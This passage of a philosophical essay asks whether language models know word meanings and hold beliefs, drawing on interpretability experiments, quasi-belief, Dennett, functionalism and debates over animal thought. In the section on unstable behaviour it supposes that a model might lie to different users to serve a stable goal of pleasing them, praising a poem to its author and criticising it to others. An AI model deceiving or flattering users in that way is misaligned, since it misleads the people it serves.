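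The older evidence against this prediction came mostly from small or artificial cases. In 2023, for example, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and altering those vectors changed which moves the network predicted. But Othello is a closed game whose squares don't mean anything outside it.

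Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the steps between input and output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, by following how its features (recurring patterns of internal activity) influence one another. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same core features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that machinery specific to each language handled only the last step of putting the answer into words. A feature that becomes active for equivalent words in three languages responds to more than which token was present.

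Gurnee and colleagues published a larger study of Anthropic's models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in July 2026. They first found a direction in the network's vectors for each token in its vocabulary. To do this, they calculated how a small change to a vector in a middle layer would change the final vectors, from which the model chooses its words, at that point in the text or later. They averaged this derivative, ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(middle), over a thousand prompts. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, most disposes the model to say "spider" at some point. Looking for such directions in a vector gives a list of concepts that the model is in a position to mention, even if it never does.

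One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the vectors contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the answer that fit the replacement the model's top-ranked output 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

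Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers themselves, to test whether the "spider" direction has some "8" mixed into it, so that exchanging the animals inserts the new answer directly. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

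The researchers also tested the same exchange on many questions. If the model uses its "France" direction as a general stand-in for France, replacing it with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In their example, it changed all three. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such exchanges succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries. They worked badly for number words, possibly because the model doesn't use the directions for those words to represent small numbers.

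The researchers also asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers, and replacing them with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long". The model also keeps track of which language it is processing. When the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it identified the passage as French. Asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer cannot encode the fact that its input is language.

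These results are strong evidence against the view that a model only looks up which tokens go together. The models come close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition of an implicit intention, which requires only the right connections between internal representations and behaviour. However, the method finds directions only for single tokens, and no one can make sense of some of its readings. The researchers were also studying their employer's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which gives some reassurance about the method but does not independently check the figures.

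A sceptic can also point out that each direction is, by construction, a tendency to say a certain word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" might then show only that one such tendency leads to another, in a network of associations more abstract than we expected. The Chinese example makes it less plausible that these associations hold only between words of one language. It doesn't rule out a system that connects words across all languages without connecting any of them to spiders.

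### The English* argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give an argument that does not depend on how the network works. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They use the case against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that language models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The case is equally a problem for anyone who thinks that the models know what words mean, because they would have to explain what makes the same internal states knowledge of English in one model and of English* in the other.

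The comparison keeps the patterns in the text fixed and varies the meanings. But those patterns are how meaning could affect the model, because people choose their words partly for what they mean. The same method would show that eyesight is not sensitive to objects, since a person sees no difference if the object changes but the light entering the eye stays exactly the same. That result shows only that sight works through light, just as a text-only model can learn about meaning only through text.

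Changing the meanings while keeping the text is also harder than it looks. Suppose English* is English with the meanings of "left" and "right" swapped. Its speakers live in our world, where most people favour the right hand, so they will write that most people are left-handed. Their texts would differ from ours, so a model trained on them would differ too.

The same texts could also exist in a different world. Putnam imagined a distant planet where people use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like water and fills the lakes and taps, but has a different chemical make-up. A model trained on that planet's texts could be identical to one trained on ours. A person brought up there could likewise have the same brain as one of us, ignoring the fact that brains contain water. Putnam concluded that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, not that nobody knows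 what "water" means.

However, some changes that a person would notice could leave text the same. In a world where the colours of things had shifted, so that blood looked the way grass looks to us, people could still write the same sentences about "red" blood and "green" grass. A sighted visitor from our world would notice the change at once, but a text-only model would process the books of both worlds alike. The model does differ in this way from a sighted speaker, but at least for colour words it differs little from someone blind from birth, and we don't normally say that blind people have no idea what "red" means.

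A defender of the English* argument might instead keep our world and reassign the meanings more cleverly. Putnam also showed that we can reinterpret the words of a language so that "cat" refers to cherries in certain circumstances and every sentence remains true or false as before. Speakers of such a language could write just what we write, and could also say just what we say when a cat walks in. If this shows that models do not know what "cat" means, it may show the same about people, unless something other than their use of the word, such as a conscious thought or a causal connection with cats, settles what people mean. The English* argument does not say what that other thing is.

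### Models that take images

Many current models accept pictures as well as text, which affects the English* argument. If the training data include photographs of bats captioned "a bat", then speakers who use "bat" for cats will supply different photographs, and the resulting model will be different too. To keep the models the same, we would have to change how things look, or keep their looks and change something hidden, as in the case of water.

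The model also connects pictures with the concepts it uses for words. In 2024, researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that were active for both text and images of the same thing. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an image of a face, they found the concept of a face in the middle layers, in the same form as concepts that come from text. So the model does not connect the word "face" to faces only through other words.

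It is less clear that this gives the model the direct grounding that Harnad requires. A model that can pick out horses and stripes in photographs has what it needs to learn what "zebra" means in the way he described. But a photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers, and the man in Searle's room could work through those numbers on paper without seeing a horse. So although Harnad exempts robots from Searle's argument, the exemption doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that receives image files.

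Millière and Buckner describe a view on which images matter less than either side supposes. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for that reason. Text carries such information because people who deal with the world wrote it. Training a model on human judgments of its answers then favours states that help it get the facts right. If this is correct, a text-only model can represent the world, while a model that takes images might fail to if its training never rewarded accuracy.

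### The evidence by account

The evidence that language models know what words mean is strongest if knowing a word is mastering its role in reasoning. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes what the model infers, and replacing "France" with "China" can change several inferences together. A philosopher who holds this account could say that the models already know many meanings, though patchily, and would have little need for a weaker sense of "understand". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that even perfect conformity to the rules for "and" is not enough, since an electrical circuit can have the same structure. But the circuit has nothing corresponding to the sentences that "and" joins. They reply that a model's sentences express nothing either, a claim that depends on the arguments we have already examined. Millière and Buckner raise a better objection, that Ned Block's version of the account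 also required connections with the senses and with action. They add that statistical patterns may only simulate a role in reasoning, with nothing to make one inference right and another wrong.

If knowing a word is the ability to use it, a model does better than the man in the room. Gurnee and colleagues' test cases include models that search software for bugs and edit the code, which is a fairly ordinary way of acting on what one reads. In their Spanish example, the ability to use a language also seems separate from the ability to report which language it is. After the exchange, the model said that each of eight passages was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish, as if the skill did not depend on the concept it used to describe the language.

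The experiments have hardly addressed whether models know the truth conditions of sentences. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" involve the same concepts, but different things would make them true. Gurnee and colleagues admit that their method treats a model's internal state as a bag of concepts and does not show how the concepts fit together. Millière and Buckner mention earlier experiments in which models used matching vectors to tie things to their properties, so models may well represent that structure. But a few successes with single words do not establish that a model knows what would make a whole sentence true.

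A text-only model does not meet Harnad's requirement for grounding because all its connections run through words, and a model that takes images meets it only in part. Mollo and Millière's account is easier for a model to satisfy, but it explains only how a model's states could be about horses, not how that connection could be available to the model itself. The experiments with "spider" and "ant" help with this second question because they show that the model can use its internal concepts to answer questions it has not seen in that form.

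On Pettit's view, understanding requires something like perceiving what people say, whether or not one also knows what they say. Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which the vector for one word was a mixture of two country names. In the early layers, the model's internal state varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled sharply on one country or the other, much as a person hears an unclear word as one thing or another. If taking a word in a particular way is enough for this kind of perception, models seem to have at least a functional counterpart of it. If the perception has to be an experience, as ordinary hearing is, the result leaves the question open.

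None of this shows that the model consciously grasps meaning. Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts they found with the thoughts that people can report and reason with, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. When they suppressed these concepts, the model's descriptions of its own supposed experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its description of how someone feels on opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The change is therefore evidence about the model's ability to write about experience in general.

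## How the functional sense is defined

A system understands-F a sentence if one of its states plays the functional role of understanding, but this definition doesn't specify that role. Philosophers have proposed several ways to specify it, though most of them concern belief. They disagree on whether behaviour is enough or whether the system's internal workings also matter, so some count far more machines as believers than others do.

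Suppose a user asks a coding model, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to install a web server on a machine. The model runs apt-get, a program that installs software on many Linux systems, and refers to "the Linux box" in its notes. But the machine is a Mac and doesn't have apt-get, so the command fails. The model then checks the operating system and switches to Mac commands. Most programmers would say the model believed the machine was running Linux and then found out it wasn't.

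### Quasi-belief

Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), lets programmers talk this way without deciding whether the model really believes anything. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret it as believing that *p* from its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Chalmers defines quasi-desire in the same way. Before the command fails, the coding model quasi-desires to install the server and quasi-believes that the machine runs Linux. These states explain why it ran apt-get and let us predict that it will look for settings in the folders where Linux keeps them.

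Chalmers calls this view quasi-interpretivism. Interpretivism is the theory that believing something consists in being interpretable as believing it. Chalmers says that most philosophers reject the theory because they think belief requires more. He keeps the interpretability condition but uses it only to stipulate what "quasi-belief" means.

The definition does not specify which schemes are appropriate, but it needs to restrict them somehow. Otherwise, we could also interpret the coding model as believing that the machine runs Windows and wanting the installation to fail, since running apt-get would be sensible given that belief and desire. Under a reasonable scheme, we will favor beliefs that the evidence supports and desires that fit the request.

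*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes a much stricter scheme. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical problem in which something must choose actions without seeing everything that matters. The scheme treats each internal state of a system as standing for a set of probabilities, and these have to change in the right way when new input arrives. In a simple case where the hidden facts stay the same, a state that stands for the probabilities *b*ₜ must give way, after an observation *o*, to one that stands for

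*b*ₜ₊₁(*h*) = *P*(*o* | *h*) *b*ₜ(*h*) / Σ *P*(*o* | *h*′) *b*ₜ(*h*′),

where *h* is a hypothesis and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. This is Bayes' rule. Suppose the coding model's state stands for a probability of 0.9 that the machine runs Linux and 0.1 that it is a Mac. Suppose also that apt-get is missing from 5 per cent of Linux machines and from every Mac. When the model finds the program missing, its next state must give Linux a probability of (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1), or about 0.31.

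Transformers can approach this standard in artificial settings. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' vectors came to encode the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to each hidden state. But people rarely revise their opinions so exactly, and a scheme for everyday use has to tolerate mistakes.

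### The intentional stance

Dennett had long before offered nearly the same condition as a theory of belief itself. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player cannot calculate what the circuits of a chess computer will do, but she can predict that it will take her undefended queen. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the full sense. So the behaviour that gives the coding model a quasi-belief on Chalmers's definition comes close to giving it a belief on Dennett's.

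This kind of view defines belief and desire in terms of each other, as in the definitions Goldstein and Levinstein quote from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Running apt-get would install the server if the machine ran Linux, so the model's action fits both definitions.

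Dennett's condition is slightly stronger than Chalmers's. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes "pure" interpretationism, which requires only that a system be interpretable as a believer, from versions that add a further condition. Dennett adds that attributing beliefs to the system must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

The coding model probably meets this condition. Someone with enough time could calculate its next token from its weights, but the calculation would not show that a dozen of its later commands will fail for the same reason. Saying that the model predicts likely text doesn't help much either. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that this explanation, like one in terms of matrix multiplication, fits whatever a model produces. Neither explanation lets us predict a particular output.

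Whether a way of predicting something works is a matter of fact, so Dennett does not mean that belief is in the eye of the beholder. *Interpretivism* quotes him describing the view that asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have style, and notes that he does not hold it.

### Functional role

Functionalists define a mental state by what typically causes it and what it typically causes. For the coding model to believe that the machine runs Linux, it must have a state that arises from suitable evidence, such as a remark by the user or the names of files. The state must combine with the model's goals to produce suitable commands and lead to further conclusions, for example that capital letters matter in file names. It should also disappear when the evidence counts against it.

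Unlike Chalmers's and Dennett's conditions, this condition requires a single state to produce all the behaviour. If unconnected mechanisms happened to produce the command and the remark about "the Linux box", we could still interpret the model as believing that the machine ran Linux, but no single state would play the role of that belief. We can test for such a state by changing it and seeing whether the commands, remarks and conclusions all change together. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test, with mixed success, when they replaced "France" with "China" and looked at the answers to several questions.

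The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. That looks like a problem for language models, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the vectors a model computes do change as a conversation adds information. In the example, the model drops its assumption about Linux as soon as it checks the operating system. But they admit that Helton's test may exclude whatever the model stores permanently in its weights. If so, the model could believe during a conversation that this machine runs Linux without having any lasting beliefs about Linux.

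Functionalism by itself also does not settle which parts of the role of human belief a state must have to count as a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and that some theorists make this discomfort part of what belief is. On that view, a coding model would have to be bothered in some way by the failed command to have a belief about it. If the discomfort is only a fact about human beings, its absence in the model doesn't matter.

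One response is to allow for degrees. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account implies that a system with the right dispositions in behaviour and thought could be a borderline case of a believer even without conscious experience.

### Internal representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense, so they are not proposing a weaker one. A defender of the split can still use their conditions, because none of them requires a model to know what any word means. They take five from different theories of what it is for an internal state to represent something. Applied to the coding model, these are:

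- **Information.** The state makes it more probable that the machine runs Linux.
- **Causal power.** The state affects what the model does.
- **Reasoning.** Its effects follow familiar patterns of reasoning, such as inferring from "This is Linux" that a Mac program will not run.
- **Structure.** The model's states for different operating systems stand in relations that match the relations between the systems, so that those for two versions of Linux are more alike than those for Linux and Windows.
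- **Selection.** Training produced the state because it helped the model to keep track of such things, much as natural selection produces eyes.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five conditions, though they do not claim that representation requires every one. The second condition guards against an easy mistake in experiments. Researchers may train a separate program to detect from a model's vectors that a machine runs Linux. But if the vectors preserve the earlier text, that program could infer the operating system from that text even if the model never does. This is why the researchers who studied Othello-GPT also altered its vectors.

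A model can represent something without believing it. If a user with a Mac asks how she would install a server on Linux, the model needs to represent Linux to answer her, but it should not conclude that her machine runs it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a believer may have to mark some of its representations as true, and say that researchers disagree about whether models do this. Their main additional requirement is that the model have stable dispositions to act. The representation has to guide the model towards its goals, for instance by making it run Linux commands when the task is to get the server working.

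Coding models provide some of the best evidence for such dispositions, since they break a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open, because the user sets the model's goal and a new session normally begins without any memory of the last one. Neither fact matters much in the web server case. An employee may install a web server only because her manager told her to, and a person with severe amnesia can believe that the computer in front of her runs Linux. Their more serious worry is that training produces shallow tendencies that depend heavily on how a request is worded.

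### Likeness to a human brain

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright first suggests that to understand is to process information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. He then refines this to using structures "functionally comparable" to those critical to understanding in the brain. He leaves out the experience itself because we can't find out whether a machine has it.

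His main evidence is that language models give similar vectors to words with similar meanings. He compares the vector for "tiger" to whatever structure in the brain represents what a person knows about tigers. He concludes that models have key elements of understanding but not all of them.

To apply Wright's definition to the coding model, we would have to know what happens in the brain of a programmer who takes a machine to be running Linux. He admits that we know too little about both brains and models to make a full comparison. The definition also excludes a system that does everything understanding does for us by completely different means, although functional definitions usually aim to include such systems.

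More fundamentally, a defender of the split cannot simply adopt Wright's definition, because the structures critical to understanding a sentence presumably include those that enable us to know what its words mean. Wright accepts this, since he argues that models, like brains, connect words with meanings. He is trying to show that Searle was wrong about meaning, but understanding-F is supposed to be possible even if Searle was right.

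### How much each definition lets in

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by fitting words from what a user typed into ready-made replies. If you told it that your server ran Linux, it might ask why you mentioned your server. A thermostat is simpler still, with a part that responds to temperature and switches the heating on or off.

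In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation of fixed length on any topic because its makers had stored a sensible reply to everything a person might have said up to that point. It would look up the whole conversation so far and print the stored reply. Block thought the machine would have no intelligence, however well it talked, so behaviour could not be enough for intelligence. If each conversation could be any string of a thousand tokens from a list of 50,000, there would be about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible conversations. Even if only a tiny fraction made sense, nobody could build the machine.

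| Definition | ELIZA | Block's lookup table | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-belief | A few, on a generous scheme of interpretation | As many as a person who said the same things | One or two, about temperature |
| Intentional stance | No. Its rules explain its replies better. | Probably | No. Its mechanism explains everything it does. |
| Functional role | No | No. Different entries have no state in common. | Only if a very simple role is enough |
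| Representation and action | No | No. It looks up answers without reasoning. | No. Its state carries information and has effects, but plays no part in reasoning. |
| Likeness to a brain | No | No | No |

Quasi-belief is the broadest of these notions. Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", and that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a map can be interpreted as believing that the flat takes up a certain space. The same reasoning seems to apply to a thermostat, though Searle and the computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed about whether thermostats have beliefs. Congdon thinks this breadth makes the notion too weak. He argues that the chatbot ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet it seems to differ in kind from a language model.

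Congdon is right that the word "quasi-belief" does not distinguish the coding model from a thermostat, but the quasi-beliefs they have are different. A thermostat's quasi-beliefs affect only how it controls the heating. The coding model's quasi-belief about Linux affects its commands, its explanations and its response when something goes wrong, and the model can have quasi-beliefs about almost any subject. A definition in terms of behaviour cannot settle whether this is a difference in kind.

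The lookup table is a harder case for Dennett. After watching it discuss a Linux machine, we could predict its next reply better by supposing that it believes the machine runs Linux than by remembering that it is a lookup table. Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, in which Martians use a distant computer full of stored instructions to make a body behave like a human being. *Interpretivism* argues that neither the Martians nor the distance should affect our opinion of the body's mental life, and that our opinion should be the same if the computer were brain-sized and inside the skull. Our doubts about the body's mental life therefore probably come from the way the computer works.

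A defender of Dennett can say that no such machine could exist, so the example has no bearing on real systems. The intentional stance could then still serve as a practical guide, but a theory of what belief is ought to give the right answer about impossible machines too. Functional role handles the case better, because the table has separate entries for the questions about installing a server and about file names, and no single state that shapes both replies.

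### Unstable behaviour

All definitions that rely on behaviour face the objection that a slight change in a prompt can make a language model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs. Congdon similarly argues that telling a model to play a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs, so they are more accurately described as predictions that depend on the context.

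Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour. A model may be too inconsistent about some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but consistent enough about others to have many. He thinks experience with current models supports this. The coding model keeps treating the machine as a Linux system through several commands and stops treating it as one when it has a reason to. That is enough for a quasi-belief about this machine, even if the model is inconsistent about unrelated subjects.

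Congdon's villain is also less of a problem than it seems, because people can play villains too, and we don't say that their beliefs have changed. We could ask the coding model to write a scene in which someone insists that the machine runs Windows, and then ask it to continue the installation. If it goes back to Linux commands, its quasi-belief didn't change. If it starts using Windows commands, the result supports Congdon's objection.

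Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two other replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This fits well with Chalmers's view that when we use a chatbot we are talking to a thread, a series of computing steps each of which takes over the record of the conversation so far. Jonathan Birch doubts that such a series amounts to anything with a mind, since a provider may spread a conversation over several models. He concludes that the characters we seem to meet in these conversations exist only in our imagination. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this conclusion in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

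The second reply is that a model with stable beliefs may tell different people different things because it is lying to serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. This might explain why it praises a poem to the poet and criticizes it to someone else. But if we can explain every inconsistency as a lie, nothing the model says will count against our view of what it believes. We would need a way to identify the lies, such as checking which answer the model acts on.

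Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the complaint more directly. They inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it helped to predict the model's responses to new prompts. For instance, a coding model that was 90 per cent confident that a machine ran Linux should be willing to try a Linux command unless failure would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good. Smolin and Wilder found that the notion of belief was useful for describing highly capable models, and that more capable models were generally more predictable in this way. The result supports Chalmers's reply, since it concerns what an observer can predict. It does not show that one internal state is responsible for the predictable behaviour, as a functional role would require.

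Individual mistakes are also weak evidence that a system has no beliefs. In one riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees his injured son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, though they know that the ark was Noah's.

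### How "quasi-belief" comes to mean "not a belief"

On Chalmers's definition, a quasi-belief can also be a belief. A programmer who types apt-get because she thinks the machine runs Linux has a quasi-belief too, since we can interpret her behaviour in the required way, and she also has a belief. The coding model's quasi-belief could also be a belief. In the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers was careful to say that the models we talk to are "at least" quasi-agents.

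The prefix "quasi-" makes it easy to forget that a model with quasi-beliefs might also have beliefs. In ordinary English, the prefix usually suggests that something is not quite the real thing, as when we call a theory quasi-scientific. Someone may begin by saying, "I don't know whether the model has beliefs, so I'll call them quasi-beliefs", and later say that it has only quasi-beliefs. The second remark denies that the model has beliefs, which the definition doesn't support. Congdon makes a related mistake when he writes that we must eventually determine whether a model has "a quasi-belief or an actual belief", since it might have both.

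People have misunderstood interpretivism in the same way. Interpretivists believe that mental states really exist and that having them amounts to being interpretable in the right way. But Slors, in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, says that people often take the view to mean that talk of mental states is useful although the states do not really exist.

A writer who gets tired of the prefix can just as easily make the opposite mistake and announce that "belief" will mean quasi-belief from now on. A few pages later, readers may mistake a sentence about what the model believes for a claim about real belief, which the writer hasn't argued for.

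### Undemanding and demanding states

Grzankowski and colleagues start with mental states themselves, so at first they don't need two senses of "believe". They think we can understand beliefs, desires and knowledge in ways that require relatively little of a system. Conscious experience probably requires much more, and rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency may too. We can therefore cautiously attribute some mental states to language models without attributing all. They call this position modest inflationism.

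Part of their case is that people readily describe language models as believing and wanting things. They treat this as evidence about our concepts, though later findings may overturn it. They draw a comparison with the word "plant". Biologists decided that kelp is not a plant, but they still followed ordinary use in choosing a group that includes all green plants, when they could have chosen a narrower one. Likewise, the argument goes, a scientific account of belief needs a good reason to exclude what people ordinarily call beliefs. This seems to give too much weight to popular opinion about a technology that is only a few years old. People learned what counts as a plant over thousands of years, and many of those who talk about a chatbot's beliefs might take it back if asked whether they meant it literally.

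Their example of an undemanding account is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, on which believing something means having an internal state with that content and the causal role we ordinarily expect of a belief. On this account, the coding model believes that the machine runs Linux if it has a state that represents this and makes it act accordingly. Grzankowski and colleagues do not insist that Fodor was right about human belief, which may also involve self-awareness or emotion. But if he was wrong, a model that meets his conditions may not have beliefs, and saying that it has beliefs in a sense defined by those conditions would be trivial.

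They answer by calling the state that Fodor described "F-belief". The F stands for Fodor, not "functional", though the two are close. They say that even if human belief involves more than this, F-belief is a real kind of mental state and not an arbitrary definition. This comes very close to splitting the word "belief", but they claim that an F-belief is mental, whereas someone who says that a model believes-F something can leave that open.

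Their argument supports part of this claim. States with Fodor's causal role may well form a real kind, since they would explain behaviour in people, animals and machines, but it does not follow that the kind is mental. Hearts and mechanical pumps move fluid, and we can study what they have in common without concluding that a pump is an organ. Searle could accept that the coding model has an internal state with the causal role of a belief about Linux and still say that the state means nothing to the model.

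## Thinking and believing without knowing word meanings

A dog knows the meanings of few words, if any, and a newborn baby knows none. Yet people readily say that the dog thinks its owner is home, or that the baby wants its milk. If they are right, thinking does not always require knowledge of meaning. Searle agrees that dogs think, so he has to explain why thinking with symbols should require knowledge of meaning when other thinking does not.

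### Malcolm's dog

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the standard example in his 1972 lecture "Thoughtless Brutes", and Davidson later retold it. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak, rears up and scratches at the trunk. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The example is persuasive because the dog is wrong. The cat's real position doesn't explain why the dog is at the oak, so we explain it by where the dog thinks the cat is.

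Malcolm was replying to Descartes, who denied that animals think. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, Descartes seems to have meant thoughts that occur to someone at a particular moment, and he took speech to be the only certain sign of them. Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so. According to Österman's *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, he held that "having the thought" implies framing a proposition, which a dog does not do. The dog thinks that the cat is up the oak without having the thought that it is. Likewise, someone who sits down to breakfast thinks that the chair will hold her, although the thought probably never crosses her mind.

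Malcolm's distinction is similar to the split between think-M and think-F, but it differs in two ways. First, Malcolm uses two phrases instead of two senses of one word, though Österman suspects he did not much care which phrase we use. Second, what Malcolm calls thinking is not an internal state with a function. He later wrote that we can say a baby reaching for its bottle believes there is milk in it, but that this means only that the baby reaches for a bottle that has fed it before, and perhaps that it will reject the bottle if the contents taste of chalk. On his view, the belief is this behaviour in these circumstances, not a cause of the behaviour.

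This seems wrong about some cases. Suppose a second dog scratches at the oak because its owner trained it to. It looks just like Malcolm's dog, but it has no belief about a cat. Malcolm could reply that the circumstances are different, since only one of the dogs was chasing anything. However, a third dog might chase the cat, lose interest, and scratch at the oak out of habit. To distinguish this dog from Malcolm's, we need to know what is making it scratch, and a functional account gives us a way to describe that cause.

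### Davidson's case against animal belief

In *Thought and talk* (1975), Davidson first argued that speaking requires thinking, which few people would dispute. Someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to utter words that are true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that these words meet that condition. Davidson then argued that thinking also requires speech. Couto (2022) cites his claim that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another, and his later remark that neither a snail nor a week-old baby is a thinking creature.

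Davidson had two preliminary arguments. One is that we can't say exactly what a dog believes. Couto imagines that Fido's owner is the President of the United States. When the owner comes home, Fido wags his tail, and we say he believes that his owner is home. But we could explain the wagging equally well by saying he believes that the President is in the White House, and nothing Fido does shows which description matches the way he thinks. The other is that having a belief about cats requires many related beliefs, such as that cats are animals and that they continue to exist when out of sight. Davidson thought we could never have adequate grounds for attributing these to a dog, because dogs can't speak.

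Neither argument shows that dogs have no beliefs. David Armstrong replied that when we say Fido believes the cat is up the tree, we usually mean only to pick out the situation that his belief is about, and leave open how he thinks of it. The argument about related beliefs also proves too much if it requires two believers to share their background beliefs, because no two people share all of theirs about cats either. Davidson relied mainly on a different argument:

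1. A creature that has thoughts of any kind has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has thoughts of any kind has language.

Davidson defended premise 2 by considering surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, reach in and find nothing. You are surprised, and he took this to involve realising that your belief was false. That realisation is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. For premise 3, he argued that to have this concept you must understand that beliefs can fail to match an objective world. He thought a creature could get the idea of an objective world only by comparing its responses to things with another creature's, and that this comparison depends on language.

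Peter Carruthers objects that surprise needs no belief about belief. It could come from a mechanism that compares what you believed (there is a coin in your pocket) with what you now perceive (there is no coin). When they conflict, the mechanism widens your eyes, directs your attention to the pocket and releases chemicals that make you more alert. Feeling these changes is being surprised. The mechanism never has to represent that you believed anything.

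Experiments with babies make the objection stronger. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Roskies describes a study in which Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw two. Monkeys react similarly when something contradicts their expectations. If surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, as Davidson held, babies and monkeys have the concept without language, and premise 3 is false. If these reactions show only that a creature has noticed a mismatch, Carruthers's mechanism is enough to explain them, and surprise no longer supports premise 2.

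Davidson could require a richer concept of belief, such as the one psychologists test in young children. In the test, a child watches someone put a toy away and leave, and then another person moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. Most children fail until they are about four. But as Roskies points out, two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Some researchers think simpler versions of the test reveal the concept in babies. If that is right, even the richer concept doesn't require language.

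*Animal Belief* (2000) agrees that Davidson's argument fails but defends his conclusion differently. It argues that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. Both abilities, it argues, need language. But suppose Malcolm's dog hears the cat in the maple and runs to that tree. The dog has changed its mind about where the cat is. It's not clear why the dog must also be able to tell that its mind has changed and the cat has not moved.

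Couto reads Davidson more mildly, as meaning to show only that we could never confirm that animals think, not to deny that they do. If so, Davidson was defending a weaker claim than Searle's premise, which rules out thought altogether.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that language and thought can each survive without the other. Some adults who have lost nearly all their language through brain damage can still do arithmetic or work out what caused something. This doesn't quite answer Davidson, since these people spoke normally before the damage and could have acquired the concept of belief then. The babies are better evidence against him because they have never had language.

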